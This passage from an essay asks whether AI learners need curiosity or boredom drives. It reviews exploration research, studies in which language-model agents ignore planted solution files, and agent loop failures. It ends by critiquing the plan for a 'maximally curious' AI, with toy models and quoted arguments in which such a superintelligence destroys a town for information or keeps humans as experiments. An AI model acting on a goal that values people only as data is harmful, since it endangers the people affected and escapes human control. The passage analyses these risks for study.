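These studies mostly used games chosen because they were hard to explore. *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), by Taïga, Fedus, Bellemare and colleagues, tested whether the bonuses also helped in other games. The team added several popular bonuses, including pseudo-counts and random network distillation, to one strong learner and ran it on the whole Atari collection. The bonuses raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge. On the other hard games they did not do meaningfully better than exploring with random button presses, and on the easy games the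 bonuses that had done best on Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than random presses. Tuning the bonuses for the easy games didn't change this, and neither did five times as much training on the hard ones. Taïga and colleagues concluded that some of the progress credited to bonuses had probably come from changes to the learners.

This agrees with the remark in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that exploring at random works surprisingly well. It also counts against Byrnes's impression that curiosity drives are essential to good performance in machine learning, though not against his argument about beginners. In most Atari games, a player who presses buttons at random soon scores a few points and can build on those.

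An agent can learn how much curiosity to use, so that it uses less where curiosity doesn't help. Agent57, which Badia, Piot and colleagues presented in 2020, trains a range of strategies, from ones that pursue only the score to very curious ones, and learns which to use in each game and at each stage of training. It was the first program to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games. Branwen dismisses it as an example of a design with built-in drives that led to no later advances. He is right that today's leading systems descend from language models and not from Agent57, but that is little evidence about whether Agent57 needed its curiosity to play those games.

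*First Return, Then Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes a better counterexample, a program called Go-Explore. The program keeps an archive of situations it has reached, each with a saved copy of the game. It picks one, restores the game to that point, presses buttons at random and adds any new situations to the archive. Later it trains a player to reproduce the best routes reliably. In Montezuma's Revenge this player averaged over 40,000 points, about five times the score in the table, and the program never received a reward for novelty.

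Go-Explore's design still favors novelty, because it is more likely to restart from situations it has rarely seen. The designers moved this preference from the reward to the rule for choosing where to start. So a learner can do without a curiosity drive in the strict sense, but this one still had a built-in preference for the unexplored that it hadn't calculated or learned. The version that restores saved games also needs a simulator. A real house can't be reset to an earlier state, so a robot there would have to learn to walk back to where it left off.

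DreamerV3 found diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples, which looks like an even stronger case against the need for curiosity. To reach diamonds, a player has to gather wood, make a table and a series of tools, mine and smelt iron, and then dig deep underground. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues report in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (2025) that every agent they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps. Each agent learned a model of the game and practised inside that model. The agents had no curiosity reward, only a small incentive to keep their choices varied.

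But the agent also earned rewards on the way to the diamond. In each episode, it got a point the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from the first log to the diamond itself, and its reward changed slightly when it gained or lost health. The designers had also made blocks break faster than in the ordinary game. DreamerV3 shows that a learner can start from nothing without curiosity if somebody rewards the steps along the way. The experiment didn't test what the agent would have done if only the diamond had earned a point.

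AlphaZero had no such markers. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go and rewarded it only for the result of each game, and it went from random play to beating the strongest existing programs. It could learn from the start because it played against itself, and many games end with a winner even when both sides play badly. As it improved, so did its opponent, so winning stayed possible but not certain. A robot looking for mugs has no equally matched opponent. AlphaZero's search also gives extra weight to moves it has examined less, so, like Go-Explore, it has a preference for untried options that is separate from its reward.

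### Whether human text replaces exploration

Language models first learn by predicting text that people have written, which Branwen regards as copying recorded behaviour. He points out that GPT-4 does very well even though nobody built anything like a bodily need or a drive into it. At first sight, this seems to prove him right that a learner can succeed without a curiosity reward.

The 20-room house shows why text helps so much. A robot that picks doors by tossing a coin gets through about once in a million tries. Suppose it has read enough about houses to pick the right door nine times out of ten. It will then get through all 20 rooms with probability

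0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about once in eight tries. At that rate the reward for the mug is no longer sparse, and the robot can learn from it without any help from curiosity.

Now suppose one of the right doors looks wrong to anyone who has read about houses, so the robot picks it only 1% of the time. Its chance of reaching the mugs falls to about one in 740, compared with one in 15 if it had tossed a coin at that door. Human text helps a learner quickly reach what people have already found, but it can hold the learner back where they stopped exploring or were mistaken.

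Language models show that a machine can become very capable without a curiosity reward of its own. They can't show that such ability could have arisen without any curious creature in its history, because curious people made many of the discoveries in the text the models learned from. Byrnes's claim is about a learner with nobody to copy, which a language model is not. This reliance on curious people hardly matters to a company that has the text and wants a useful product, but it matters more if the machine is supposed to discover things that nobody has written down.

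A model might also have learned the habit of investigating from text, as well as the discoveries people made that way. Laboratory notes, detective stories and discussions of faulty software contain many accounts of people noticing something odd and following it up. Experiments on language-model agents, which use a model to carry out tasks on a computer, give some idea of how far models have learned this habit.

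### Agents that ignore what they find

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted the complete answer to each task where an agent was likely to find it. In two of their three sets of tasks, the answer was in a file in the agent's working folder, named as the solution. In the third, the help text listed a command with the description "returns the complete solution to this task". They ran each task ten times and counted how often agents found the answer and how often the agents did anything with it, such as opening the file.

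The first two columns of figures show the range across three models. The last two show the success rate of one of those models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, first without the planted answers and then with them.

| Tasks | Came across the answer | Used it | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
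| AppWorld (email, calendars and similar) | over 90% | under 7% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

In AppWorld, the description of the command appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's runs, but the model called the command in 0.5%. This is like the household robot looking for scissors, finding a list of where everything in the house is kept, and ignoring it.

An agent might ignore such a file because it suspects a trap or thinks using it would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another model review the agents' reasoning from runs where they had seen the answer but not used it. The review found no case in which an agent avoided the answer out of suspicion, and the reasoning usually didn't mention the answer. When the researchers put the same solution in the agent's instructions, agents used it and solved many more tasks. This suggests that they could understand the information but didn't stop to consider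 it when they came across it on their own.

gpt-oss-120b used the answer in 11% of Terminal-Bench runs, and in 37% when it reasoned more before each action. Instructing it to investigate every file it discovered also raised the rate. Removing a special file-editing tool, which left only the basic command line, roughly doubled the rate on the software tasks. But even with all the favourable settings combined, agents ignored most of the answers they found.

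Engländer and colleagues conclude that whatever makes agents more curious also makes them better at ordinary tasks, where no answers are planted. Their instructions to investigate had both effects, but agents with the editing tool solved more of the ordinary software tasks while taking less notice of what they found. An agent that knows its routine can lose time by exploring, just as the curiosity bonuses lowered scores on the easy Atari games.

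The agents lack the habit of following up a surprise, but the results don't show that they need a drive to acquire it. An agent that calculated the value of information would also open the file, since reading it takes one command and might finish the task. Still, the results are some evidence against the idea that models pick up useful curiosity from human text, because the agents learned the knowledge in the text much better than this habit.

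Engländer and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. In the examples that agents learn from, a tool almost always returns what the expert expected, so agents learn to fetch particular information and not to notice anything else. This explanation fits Branwen's principle that agents learn to explore only where exploring is rewarded. It also fits the researchers' results from training a model on AppWorld alone. That model solved more AppWorld tasks at the first attempt than one trained on a broader mixture (44.2% against 34.5%), but used the planted answers less often. Given ten attempts at each task, it solved fewer (65.8% against 69.0%), apparently because it kept trying the same few approaches.

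The researchers tried to train this habit by having a model imitate runs that began with some curious behaviour, runs in which files were removed and restored mid-task, and runs with misleading steps that the agent had to recover from. None of these methods made agents use the answers more often. But none of them rewarded the model for investigating, so it is still unknown whether a curiosity reward would have worked. The three models were also not the strongest available in 2026, and a stronger one might do better.

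### Curiosity bonuses in reasoning training

Researchers have also tried curiosity rewards at another stage, when a language model practises on problems with answers that a program can check. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics. In the usual training method, the model answers each problem several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat answers that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem, just as the robot learned nothing from a failed trip through the 20 rooms.

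Before this training, the model averaged 9.2% across four sets of test problems. Ordinary training with no curiosity reward raised the average by 39 points, to 48.2%. Adding the reward brought it to 50.6%, a further 2.4 points. The start-up argument gives no reason to expect failure here, because the model had already learned enough from human text to earn rewards from the beginning. It could solve 23.1% of the problems in the largest set before this training.

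The bonus is larger for answers to which the model gave a lower probability. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and the designers limit the bonus to half a point. A probable right answer might then score 1.1 and an improbable one 1.5, while a probable wrong answer scores −0.9 and an improbable one −0.5. A wrong answer always scores less than a right one. When every answer in the group is wrong, they would all score −1 without the bonus, and the model would learn nothing. With the bonus, the improbable wrong answers score above the group's average, so the model becomes less likely to repeat its most probable mistake.

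Dai and colleagues first tried a bonus for rare types of solution, modeled on visit counts. It didn't work because their sorting method put most solutions into the same few groups. In another design, the model made several separate estimates of how well an answer would score and got a bonus when the estimates disagreed. The model's average score rose from 46.5% to 48.6% with 16 estimates but barely changed with only two.

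The bonus helped only when it was reduced during training. Keeping it at full strength throughout produced 48.2%, the same as no bonus. Reducing it steadily gave 48.7%, and keeping it strong at first and then cutting it sharply gave the best result, 50.6%. Byrnes recommends the same schedule for a machine that learns from scratch, with curiosity early and none later. Here the schedule also helped a model that already knew a good deal, though these results come from one small model.

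The gains are also small. On each of two recent American mathematics competitions, the bonus added 2.5 percentage points, which is less than one problem in a set of 30. The tables give a single figure for each method and don't show how much results varied between training runs. It is also unclear whether exploration caused the improvement. During ordinary training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, while with the bonus it stayed less confident in the wrong ones. A penalty for overconfidence, with no curiosity reward, might have helped as much.

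*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) proposes rewarding variety between whole solutions, after finding that models with more varied solutions tended to reason better. This is a correlation, and good reasoners may simply know more ways to solve a problem. In *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore*, Zheng, Xing and colleagues (2025) find the points in a solution where the model was least certain what to write next, and have it try several continuations from there. They report steadier training and more fully correct solutions. Like Go-Explore, their method sends the learner back to a promising point, and the exploring comes from the procedure rather than a drive.

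### Whether the bonus measures curiosity

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that a bonus like the one in *CDE* has little to do with curiosity. The paper, which Schmidhuber co-wrote, follows his view that a curious agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions and acts where it expects those predictions to improve. A model rewarded for improbable answers learns about its own writing habits, and it could produce endless variety without learning anything about its surroundings.

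I would not want to build much on the word itself, but the distinction matters for the start-up argument. 

A beginner needs a reason to go and see what is behind a door, and a liking for unusual sentences doesn't give it one.

Amayuelas and colleagues add that pretraining gives an agent a head start that observers can easily mistake for learning. An agent that quickly finds its way around unfamiliar software may be investigating well or may have read about many similar programs. To tell the two apart, they suggest measuring whether the agent's predictions about this environment improve as it acts, and whether they improve more than those of a similar agent that hasn't seen the same observations. To test whether curiosity guides the agent, they would offer it two actions that are equally good for the task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. If the preference comes from an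 intrinsic reward, it should disappear when they remove that reward.

The paper contains no experiments of its own, but it describes systems that come close to its standard. In one, WorldLLM, a language model keeps a list of written theories about how its environment works and revises them after each round of observations. Its only reward depends on how those theories perform. Rewarding prediction error worked best, and rewarding learning progress worked less well because progress was hard to estimate.

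*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) compared agents trained only on curiosity with agents trained on the task itself. One test was Mastermind, in which a player works out a secret row of coloured pegs from feedback on each guess. The curious agents were rewarded when their guesses improved the predictions of a network that had already seen many games played at random. They did about as well as agents rewarded directly for identifying the row. In a version where one colour produced unreliable feedback, agents rewarded for surprise did worse than random guessing, while those rewarded for improving the predictions still did well.

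This is good evidence that curiosity can replace a task reward, at least when the task is to find something out. The agents with the direct reward also succeeded, so the result doesn't show that learners fail without curiosity. The system as a whole also didn't start from nothing, because the predictor had practised earlier. The method suits games in which each guess is a separate experiment. Where one situation leads to another, as in a house, Elmoznino and colleagues proved that no reward calculated from a limited number of such predictions can match the true information gain in every environment.

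### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares broadly capable agents trained from scratch on sparse rewards with and without curiosity. The Atari learners started from scratch but could only play games. The language models are broadly capable but started from human text, and DreamerV3 received rewards along the way.

Minecraft would be a reasonable place to run the test. Researchers could take a learner like DreamerV3 and remove the rewards for every item except the diamond. They would train some agents with only the diamond reward, some with a curiosity reward throughout, and some with a curiosity reward that stops partway. Each group would need the same amount of computation and its own careful tuning, because Taïga and colleagues found that improvements in the learner can be mistaken for improvements in exploration. The researchers should then test the agents on unfamiliar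 tasks in the same world to see whether they had learned anything beyond one route to a diamond.

Another group could explore as Go-Explore does, favouring rarely visited places but receiving no reward for reaching them. If that group succeeded and the plain learners failed, a beginner would need some built-in tendency to seek out unexplored places, but not necessarily a drive. Belikov has proposed a related experiment in which an agent first learns to control its movements by exploring and only later pursues goals.

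A single failure by the plain learners wouldn't be decisive, because they might have succeeded with more training, as happened in Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers would have to vary the number of steps before the first reward and measure how much training each group needed. In the 20-room house, each extra room doubles the time a robot without curiosity takes to find its first mug, but adds at most one try for a robot that remembers its mistakes and seeks out new rooms. If capable learners showed the same pattern, Byrnes would be right in practice, even though the plain learner would eventually succeed.

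## Whether an agent needs something like boredom

Curiosity gets an agent to start on something new, while boredom gets it to stop what it is doing, even if it hasn't yet found anything better to do. The household robot could leave the empty drawer because it has a built-in dislike of repetition, or because it has worked out for itself when to move on.

### What boredom does in people

*An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues, 2013) starts from the fact that people can think hard about only a few things at once. A demanding task therefore has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best thing they could be doing instead. On this account, mental effort feels unpleasant because the feeling registers that cost, not because the brain is running out of fuel. *Inattention over time-on-task*, a study of people who use other media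 while they work, applies the idea to boredom. The value of continuing a task usually falls over time while the value of switching rises, and boredom signals the change.

In *Can tasks be inherently boring?*, Charney objects that under this account no task can be boring in itself. Psychologists designed some tasks to be tedious, such as watching a screen for a rare signal, and he thinks the account can't explain why they are.

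Experiments by Andra Geana and colleagues, in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, bear on both claims. In the first, 25 students guessed the next number a computer would produce and regularly rated how bored they were. In some games the numbers clustered around a fixed average, so players could learn to guess better. In others the numbers were completely random, or the computer showed the number before the player guessed. Students were least bored by the games they could learn and most bored by the ones that gave them the answer, with the random games in between. This roughly fits Schmidhuber's use of "boredom" to mean that learning progress has fallen to zero. It also gives Charney some support, since the alternatives were the same in every game.

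In the second experiment, 20 students could leave a game whenever they liked and start another, and nobody played any game to the end. They earned the most points in games that showed them the answer but stayed longest in the games they could learn.

The third experiment supports Kurzban and colleagues. Forty students played a game with two levers for 20 minutes, knowing what they would do afterwards. Those who expected to watch an entertaining video found the game more boring than did those who expected to count the words in an article on mathematical typography. The more bored students were, the more often they tried the less familiar lever, provided they had several pulls left.

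Each follow-up task had only about ten students, and the link between boredom and exploring is a correlation. But the students' choices are informative, because a calculating agent would have chosen differently. The video couldn't start until the lever game was over, so it had no bearing on which lever to try. Students also lost points by leaving the highest-scoring games, although Geana and colleagues suggest that seeing more games may have helped them recognise the random ones sooner. Human boredom looks like a drive that follows a rough estimate of what people's surroundings offer, even when that estimate is irrelevant.

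### When to leave

The ecologist Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, published in 1976, predicts when an animal should leave one feeding place for the next. Geana and colleagues think boredom may play a similar role in the search for information, by prompting an agent to leave one source for another.

Suppose a patch of bushes yields 10 berries in the first minute, then 7, 4, 2 and 1, and the next patch is two minutes' walk away. The average rate, counting the walk, is

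R(t) = G(t) / (t + τ)

where G(t) is the number of berries gathered in t minutes and τ is the walking time.

| Minutes in the patch | Berries in the last minute | Total berries | Minutes including the walk | Berries per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 7 | 17 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 21 | 5 | 4.20 |
| 4 | 2 | 23 | 6 | 3.83 |
| 5 | 1 | 24 | 7 | 3.43 |

The animal does best by leaving after two minutes, because a third minute would add only 4 berries and it can average 4.25 a minute by moving on. In general, it should leave when the next minute would yield less than its long-run average, even if the bushes still have berries on them. If the patches were four minutes apart, the animal should stay at the same bushes for three minutes, because the longer trip would lower its best possible average to 3 berries a minute.

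The household robot could use the same rule to collect toys from a series of equally messy rooms. It can learn when to leave without knowing the best average beforehand and without any penalty for staying. Suppose it spends five minutes in the first room, collects every toy and averages 3.43 toys a minute. In the second room it leaves after three minutes, when it expects to find fewer than 3.43 toys in the next minute, and its average rises to 4.20. In the third room it leaves after two minutes and its average reaches 4.25.

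A crude drive would do almost as well here. A robot built to dislike any minute that brings fewer than 5 toys would also leave after two minutes. With the rooms four minutes apart, it would average 2.83 toys a minute instead of 3. But in a house with fewer toys to find, where even the first minute in a room brought only 4, the same robot would leave every room as soon as it could and spend most of its time walking.

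The theorem covers tasks that get worse as the agent works on them, but people also tire of tasks that stay the same. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, explain this by how the value of other options can change in the meantime. In their example, one lever always gives a reward of 1. The other lever's reward starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 every turn, with equal probability, whether or not the lever is pulled.

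The second lever's average payment stays at 0, but the agent becomes less and less sure what that lever would pay now. After two turns, it has a 25% chance of paying 2. After ten turns, it has a 38% chance of paying more than 1. The agent gets 1 less on average in the turn when it tries the second lever. If it then keeps whichever lever is better, it gains an average of 0.25 on every later turn after a two-turn wait, and 0.85 after a ten-turn wait. The agent therefore has more reason to try the second lever as time passes, even though the first is as good as ever.

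Agrawal and colleagues propose that boredom tracks this growing value. They admit that calculating it exactly is usually intractable, and in one of their simulations they replace it with a bonus that drops to 0 when the agent visits a place and then rises again over time. The agent adds the bonus to its estimates when it chooses, but its reward function stays the same. Like Go-Explore, this agent has a built-in preference for neglected options but no drive in the strict sense. A robot with such a bonus would eventually look in the empty drawer again, which is sensible in a house where someone may have since put something in it.

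### Whether boredom should fade

Byrnes and the researcher Jessica Taylor disagreed about boredom in an online discussion. Taylor wasn't worried that an AI much like a human, but without boredom, would take over. People explore partly because they get bored, and exploring is how they find useful work, show what they can do and make social connections. She thought an AI without boredom would be ineffective at anything open-ended, where nobody has laid out the tasks in advance.

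Byrnes leaned towards the opposite view. If he wanted to make a human-like AI as capable as possible, regardless of safety, he would give it boredom during its "childhood" and gradually reduce the drive to zero. He expected that by then the AI would have learned its own, more flexible ways of noticing that it was not making progress.

Byrnes compared boredom to the fear of heights. That fear is useful because falling off a cliff would stop people from achieving their other goals, but individuals don't acquire it by reasoning this out. He thinks they would have it even if they grew up somewhere it was no use. Taylor replied that learning plays a large part in fear. She said that toddlers are bad at avoiding falls on stairs, and that mountain climbers must rely mainly on reasoning about mechanics to tell which heights are dangerous. She agreed that instincts like curiosity help most at the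 beginning of life, and that an AI could later learn to pursue the same things as means to other goals.

Taylor and Byrnes disagree less than it first seemed. An AI that "fails to get bored" might never abandon a fruitless task, and Taylor is surely right that it would achieve little. But it might instead abandon fruitless tasks because it has worked out that it should, as Byrnes expects of an adult AI. They could still disagree about whether an AI could reach that stage if it never had the drive. The toy-collecting robot reached it in three rooms, but its rooms were all alike and it could count its toys every minute. A scientist may work for two years before learning whether a project was worth starting, and a beginner has no average from earlier projects to compare it with.

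### The same cheesecake for ever

An AI whose boredom had faded would try new things only as a means to something else. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible and can find out which kind is tastiest only by trying them. It might spend its first million years turning an entire galaxy into different cheesecakes, never eating the same one twice. Once further improvements had become too small to matter, it would abruptly switch to turning the rest of its billion galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found, and eat that until the end of time.

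By its own standards, the AI makes no mistake. The search uses one galaxy, a billionth of what the AI has, so it is worthwhile if it makes the remaining cheesecake more than about a billionth tastier. After the search, the AI expects no new recipe to be better than the one it has. It wouldn't miss out on useful inventions either, because it would already have explored every technology with any chance of helping. It would know that a human would find its life boring, but this wouldn't affect its plans.

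Yudkowsky and Soares set two conditions: a recipe's taste doesn't change after the AI has learned it, and the AI doesn't already count repetition as a drawback. If tastes drifted like the second lever in the example above, the AI would have to sample them again from time to time. Similarly, the household robot can never finish exploring the house, because its owners keep moving things.

Unlike the cheesecake-eater, people value variety for its own sake and tire even of the best option. Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, that this human kind of boredom is part of what makes a future worth having, and that an efficient mind would not develop it just by balancing exploration against exploitation. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* adds that a mind without a preference for novelty wouldn't adopt one, for the same reason that the cube-maker turned down happiness. A designer who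 wants a robot to learn faster can give it a boredom penalty and remove the penalty later. But if the designer hopes that a powerful AI will fill the future with many kinds of experience, the AI needs to value variety permanently.

### Language-model agents that repeat themselves

Language-model agents sometimes fail just as Taylor would expect of a mind without boredom. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) took runs in which an agent had repeated the same wrong action, recreated the situation after the third repetition, and recorded what an agent did next. Some agents repeated the action again with no sign of having noticed. Others did something different but didn't mention the repetition in their reasoning. In the best cases, an agent remarked that it had clicked the same link several times with no effect, and then tried another. The agents could see the record of the earlier attempts, so poor memory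 doesn't explain the failures.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a "step loop" as a run of steps that repeats the same action or intent without advancing the task. Including intent means the definition also covers an agent that rewords a search ten times while looking for the same missing page.

A loop can also run with nothing to end it. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 faults, across 47 projects, that could keep an agent calling models or tools with no effective limit. Such a loop can run up a large bill or repeat an action in the outside world, such as sending the same email. The scan finds only faults its program can recognise, so it doesn't show how common such faults are. They are also partly faults in the software around the model, which should have stopped the run however badly the model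 was choosing.

The usual remedies are simple. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a limit on the number of steps, such as 50, and a "stuck" procedure that starts when nothing has changed for several steps. It also recommends checking for repeated actions. The program turns each action into a short code, called a hash, and reports a loop if

hash(actionᵢ) = hash(actionⱼ) and j − i ≤ W

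where j is a later step than i and W is the number of steps the program looks back. With W set to 3, the check catches an agent that keeps cycling through the same three actions. It misses the reworded searches, because changing a single word changes the code. It would also interrupt an agent that was right to repeat itself, for example by checking every minute whether a download had finished.

Like the kettle's cut-off switch, none of these remedies is a drive.

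Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found a stranger remedy when they tested language models on a lockbox, a puzzle with four moving parts that block one another in ways the player has to discover. In simulation, GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials when it received accurate reports of what each move had done. When the researchers reversed the reports at random 40% of the time, it succeeded about 2.85 times as often.

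GPT-4o tended to repeat sequences of three or more moves, and its success rate fell as these loops became more common. Loops were about 26% rarer when 40% of the reports were reversed. The false reports seem to have broken up the repetition, much as an occasional random move does for a simple learner. False information shouldn't help a good problem-solver, and GPT-4o is far behind the best models of 2026. The evidence is also only a correlation, from 30 trials at each level of noise. A fairer test would block repeated sequences while reporting every result accurately.

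Zenkri and Brock also tested a strategy on the real lockbox, modelled on how people solve such puzzles, that finds out by trial and error which parts block which. It solved the puzzle every time, while o1, another older language model, solved it 80% of the time at best. This suggests that an agent that learned enough from its failed moves wouldn't need a separate push to stop repeating them. Even a crude push still helps agents that don't learn so well.

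### Whether a bored machine would be dangerous

In Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?* (2021), the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou worries about machines that can get bored. He describes boredom as an alarm that signals an unsatisfactory situation, together with a push to do something else. He expects future machines to have it, because machines that learn on their own would get stuck without it. Bored people have set forests on fire, stolen a tank and even committed mass murder. Elpidorou concludes that bored machines might become destructive too, and that people who confined a superintelligence might also have to entertain it. He doesn't claim certainty about any of this.

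Elon Musk expressed a similar worry more casually in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison. He said Tesla probably shouldn't put too much intelligence into a car, because it might get bored, and that nobody would put Einstein in one.

Elpidorou's argument depends on two different ideas of boredom, the one in his definition and the one people experience. A program that detects loops and starts a "stuck" procedure more or less fits the definition, because it has both an alarm and a push, but nobody expects it to cause the harms he describes. His evidence for those harms comes from people, who also have tempers, grudges and a taste for excitement. Texas A&M University (2025) reports the psychologist Heather Lench's finding that people in monotonous surroundings seek novelty, whether pleasant or unpleasant. The human push therefore seems fairly indiscriminate, but designers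 can decide what a machine does when its alarm goes off. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent that can't finish a task should explain what it has done and why it stopped, and save its work so that it can resume later.

Whether Musk's car could get bored depends more on its goals than on its intelligence. If it calculates, and its only goal is to complete its journeys safely and on time, it has no other use for its spare intelligence, so the opportunity cost of driving is zero however intelligent it becomes. The same is true of the chess engine Stockfish when it plays a beginner.

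A car that wanted something besides driving could be a problem even if it never got bored. If the cheesecake-eater were running a car, every journey would keep it away from cheesecake, and it would leave as soon as it could. Music or puzzles wouldn't make it stay. The designers would have given it the wrong goals.

A car with a built-in reward for novelty is the closest match to what Musk has in mind. Suppose it earns 1 point for arriving on time, 0.5 for arriving late and 0.1 for each street it has never driven down. Arriving late by way of eight new streets earns 1.3 points, so it takes that detour rather than arriving on time by familiar streets. It would harm people only if doing so were its best remaining source of novelty and nothing in its reward penalized harm. If it could erase its record of the streets it had seen, it might do that instead, much as Metoyer's agents pressed the button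 that reset their needs. Giving the car more varied journeys might help, and so would reducing the novelty reward once it had learned to drive.

A car controlled by a language model is harder to judge, because the model would have been trained on a lot of text about how bored people behave. Anthropic's experiment with the "desperate" pattern shows that an emotion-like state learned from text can change what a model does. We don't know whether a pattern for boredom would make a model abandon a dull job. In the failures that researchers documented in 2025 and 2026, agents instead persisted too long, repeatedly clicking a link that did nothing.

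## Whether an agent driven only by curiosity would be safe

Musk worries that a clever car might get bored, but he is more optimistic about curiosity. In 2023, when his AI company xAI was new, he proposed making its AI as curious as possible. He expected such a machine to try to understand the universe and to favour humanity, because people make the universe more interesting. If he is right, the designers of a superintelligence don't have to make it care about people, because a curious one will keep us in order to learn from us.

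### Musk's case

Musk presented the plan as an alternative to programming morality into a machine, which requires deciding whose morality to use. He also feared that a machine with a precise idea of good behaviour could flip to the exact opposite. This is called the "Waluigi effect", after Luigi's opposite in the Super Mario games.

Musk argued for the plan at length in his February 2026 interview with Patel and Collison. xAI's mission is to understand the universe. Musk thinks that understanding requires curious minds to exist, so an AI with this mission would want intelligence to last and spread. He thinks it would also want to know where humanity is heading, which it couldn't find out if it wiped humanity out. Musk loves Mars but admits that it is mostly rocks, and he finds Earth much more interesting.

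The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* quotes a video clip in which Musk calls a maximally curious AI the safest kind. He thinks this is probably true, and it is the best plan he can think of. He doesn't expect people to stay in charge. If machines become a million times as intelligent as we are, he thinks it would be foolish to assume we could control them, so all we can do is try to give them the right values.

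Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding agents for learning progress, is also optimistic. In an interview in The Hindu, headlined *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he compares teaching a machine to bringing up a child. Parents let children explore, punish them for burning ants with a lens, and hope they adopt their parents' values. He grants that nobody can prove the children will always do the right thing, especially if they are smarter than their parents. His optimism therefore depends on a good upbringing as well as curiosity.

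In another interview, BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber expects AIs to be much less interested in us. He says superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in one another, just as frogs are mostly interested in other frogs and politicians in other politicians. This doesn't alarm him, because people don't kill ants just for being less intelligent, and he says that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the people. On this view, we would survive because the machines ignored us. But builders destroy ants' nests without checking for them, so the comparison is more reassuring about humanity's survival than about the safety of any particular town.

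### More interesting than what?

Patel agreed that people are more interesting than rocks, but doubted that they are the most interesting thing a superintelligence could make out of the same atoms. Musk replied that variety matters as well as quantity. He argued that eliminating humanity would gain the AI only a few more robots or solar cells, all much alike, and that it would lose everything it could have learned from people. Patel pointed out that the AI could build a million different kinds of robot and perhaps keep people too. Musk answered only that people would not be in control.

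The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also argues, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, that an AI that wants variety can make its robots different from one another. He thinks that leaving people alone to see what they do is very unlikely to be the best way to get interesting results. Soares similarly objects that keeping people around is not the most efficient way to satisfy curiosity. A machine that wants as much of something as possible looks for the best option it can find, not just one that is better than bare rock.

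Patel also noted that humans are trying to understand the universe, yet they haven't helped chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that we could have exterminated chimpanzees but set up protected areas instead. That is true, but many of the people who protect chimpanzees care about them, and curiosity has also led people to keep chimpanzees in laboratories.

### A town worth ten units

Suppose a machine can study a town in two ways. By watching, it learns 5 units of information in the first year and half as much in each later year, which comes to

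5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10

It could instead run an experiment that destroys the town and yields 40 units at once. If the machine counts only information, it will choose the experiment, which yields four times as much. It would do so without hostility, since the townspeople matter to it only as a source of information. A patch of bare rock might yield 0.1 units, so the town is a hundred times as interesting as the rock, just as Musk says, but the machine would still destroy it.

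The machine might delay the experiment. If a discovery loses 10% of its value for each year of delay, waiting one year reduces its value by 4 units. The first year of watching adds 5 units, so the machine waits. A second year would add only 2.5, so the machine destroys the town after one year.

Musk could reply that real towns don't run out of surprises. He expects an AI to want to see how humanity develops, and in this example a town that yielded 5 new units every year forever would survive, because the machine would gain more from each year of watching than it lost by the delay. But Patel's objection would still apply. The machine would replace the townspeople if it could get 6 units a year from something else and lost little in making the switch.

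Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects that people would eventually stop surprising a curious machine. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), he points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually come to harm. Scientists have occasionally set up colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to other experiments, such as measuring how long a rat will struggle before it drowns. Similarly, after a thousand years of studying contented people, a machine might find intelligent lizards more interesting.

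Even while the machine remains interested in people, it may not treat them well. Alexander suggests that it might find suffering as interesting as happiness and make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might keep people in tanks and prod them. Or it might scan everyone, destroy the originals and study simulations, which wouldn't need much detail if it only wanted to learn general principles.

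A good enough copy would remove whatever protection the town has, because the machine could collect all 10 units by watching the copy and would lose nothing by destroying the real town. Musk's side can reasonably answer that a simulation contains only what its maker already knows or has measured. The machine would need some real people to discover its mistakes about them, but it wouldn't need all eight billion or need them to be free.

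### What a penalty for harm must achieve

Designers could subtract a penalty, P, whenever the machine destroys a town. If the machine chose only once, P would have to be more than 30, the difference between the experiment and watching. P may have to be larger because the machine can reconsider every year, when it has less left to learn by watching. The table does not include any loss from delay.

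| Years already spent watching | Units left to learn by watching | Penalty needed to protect the town |
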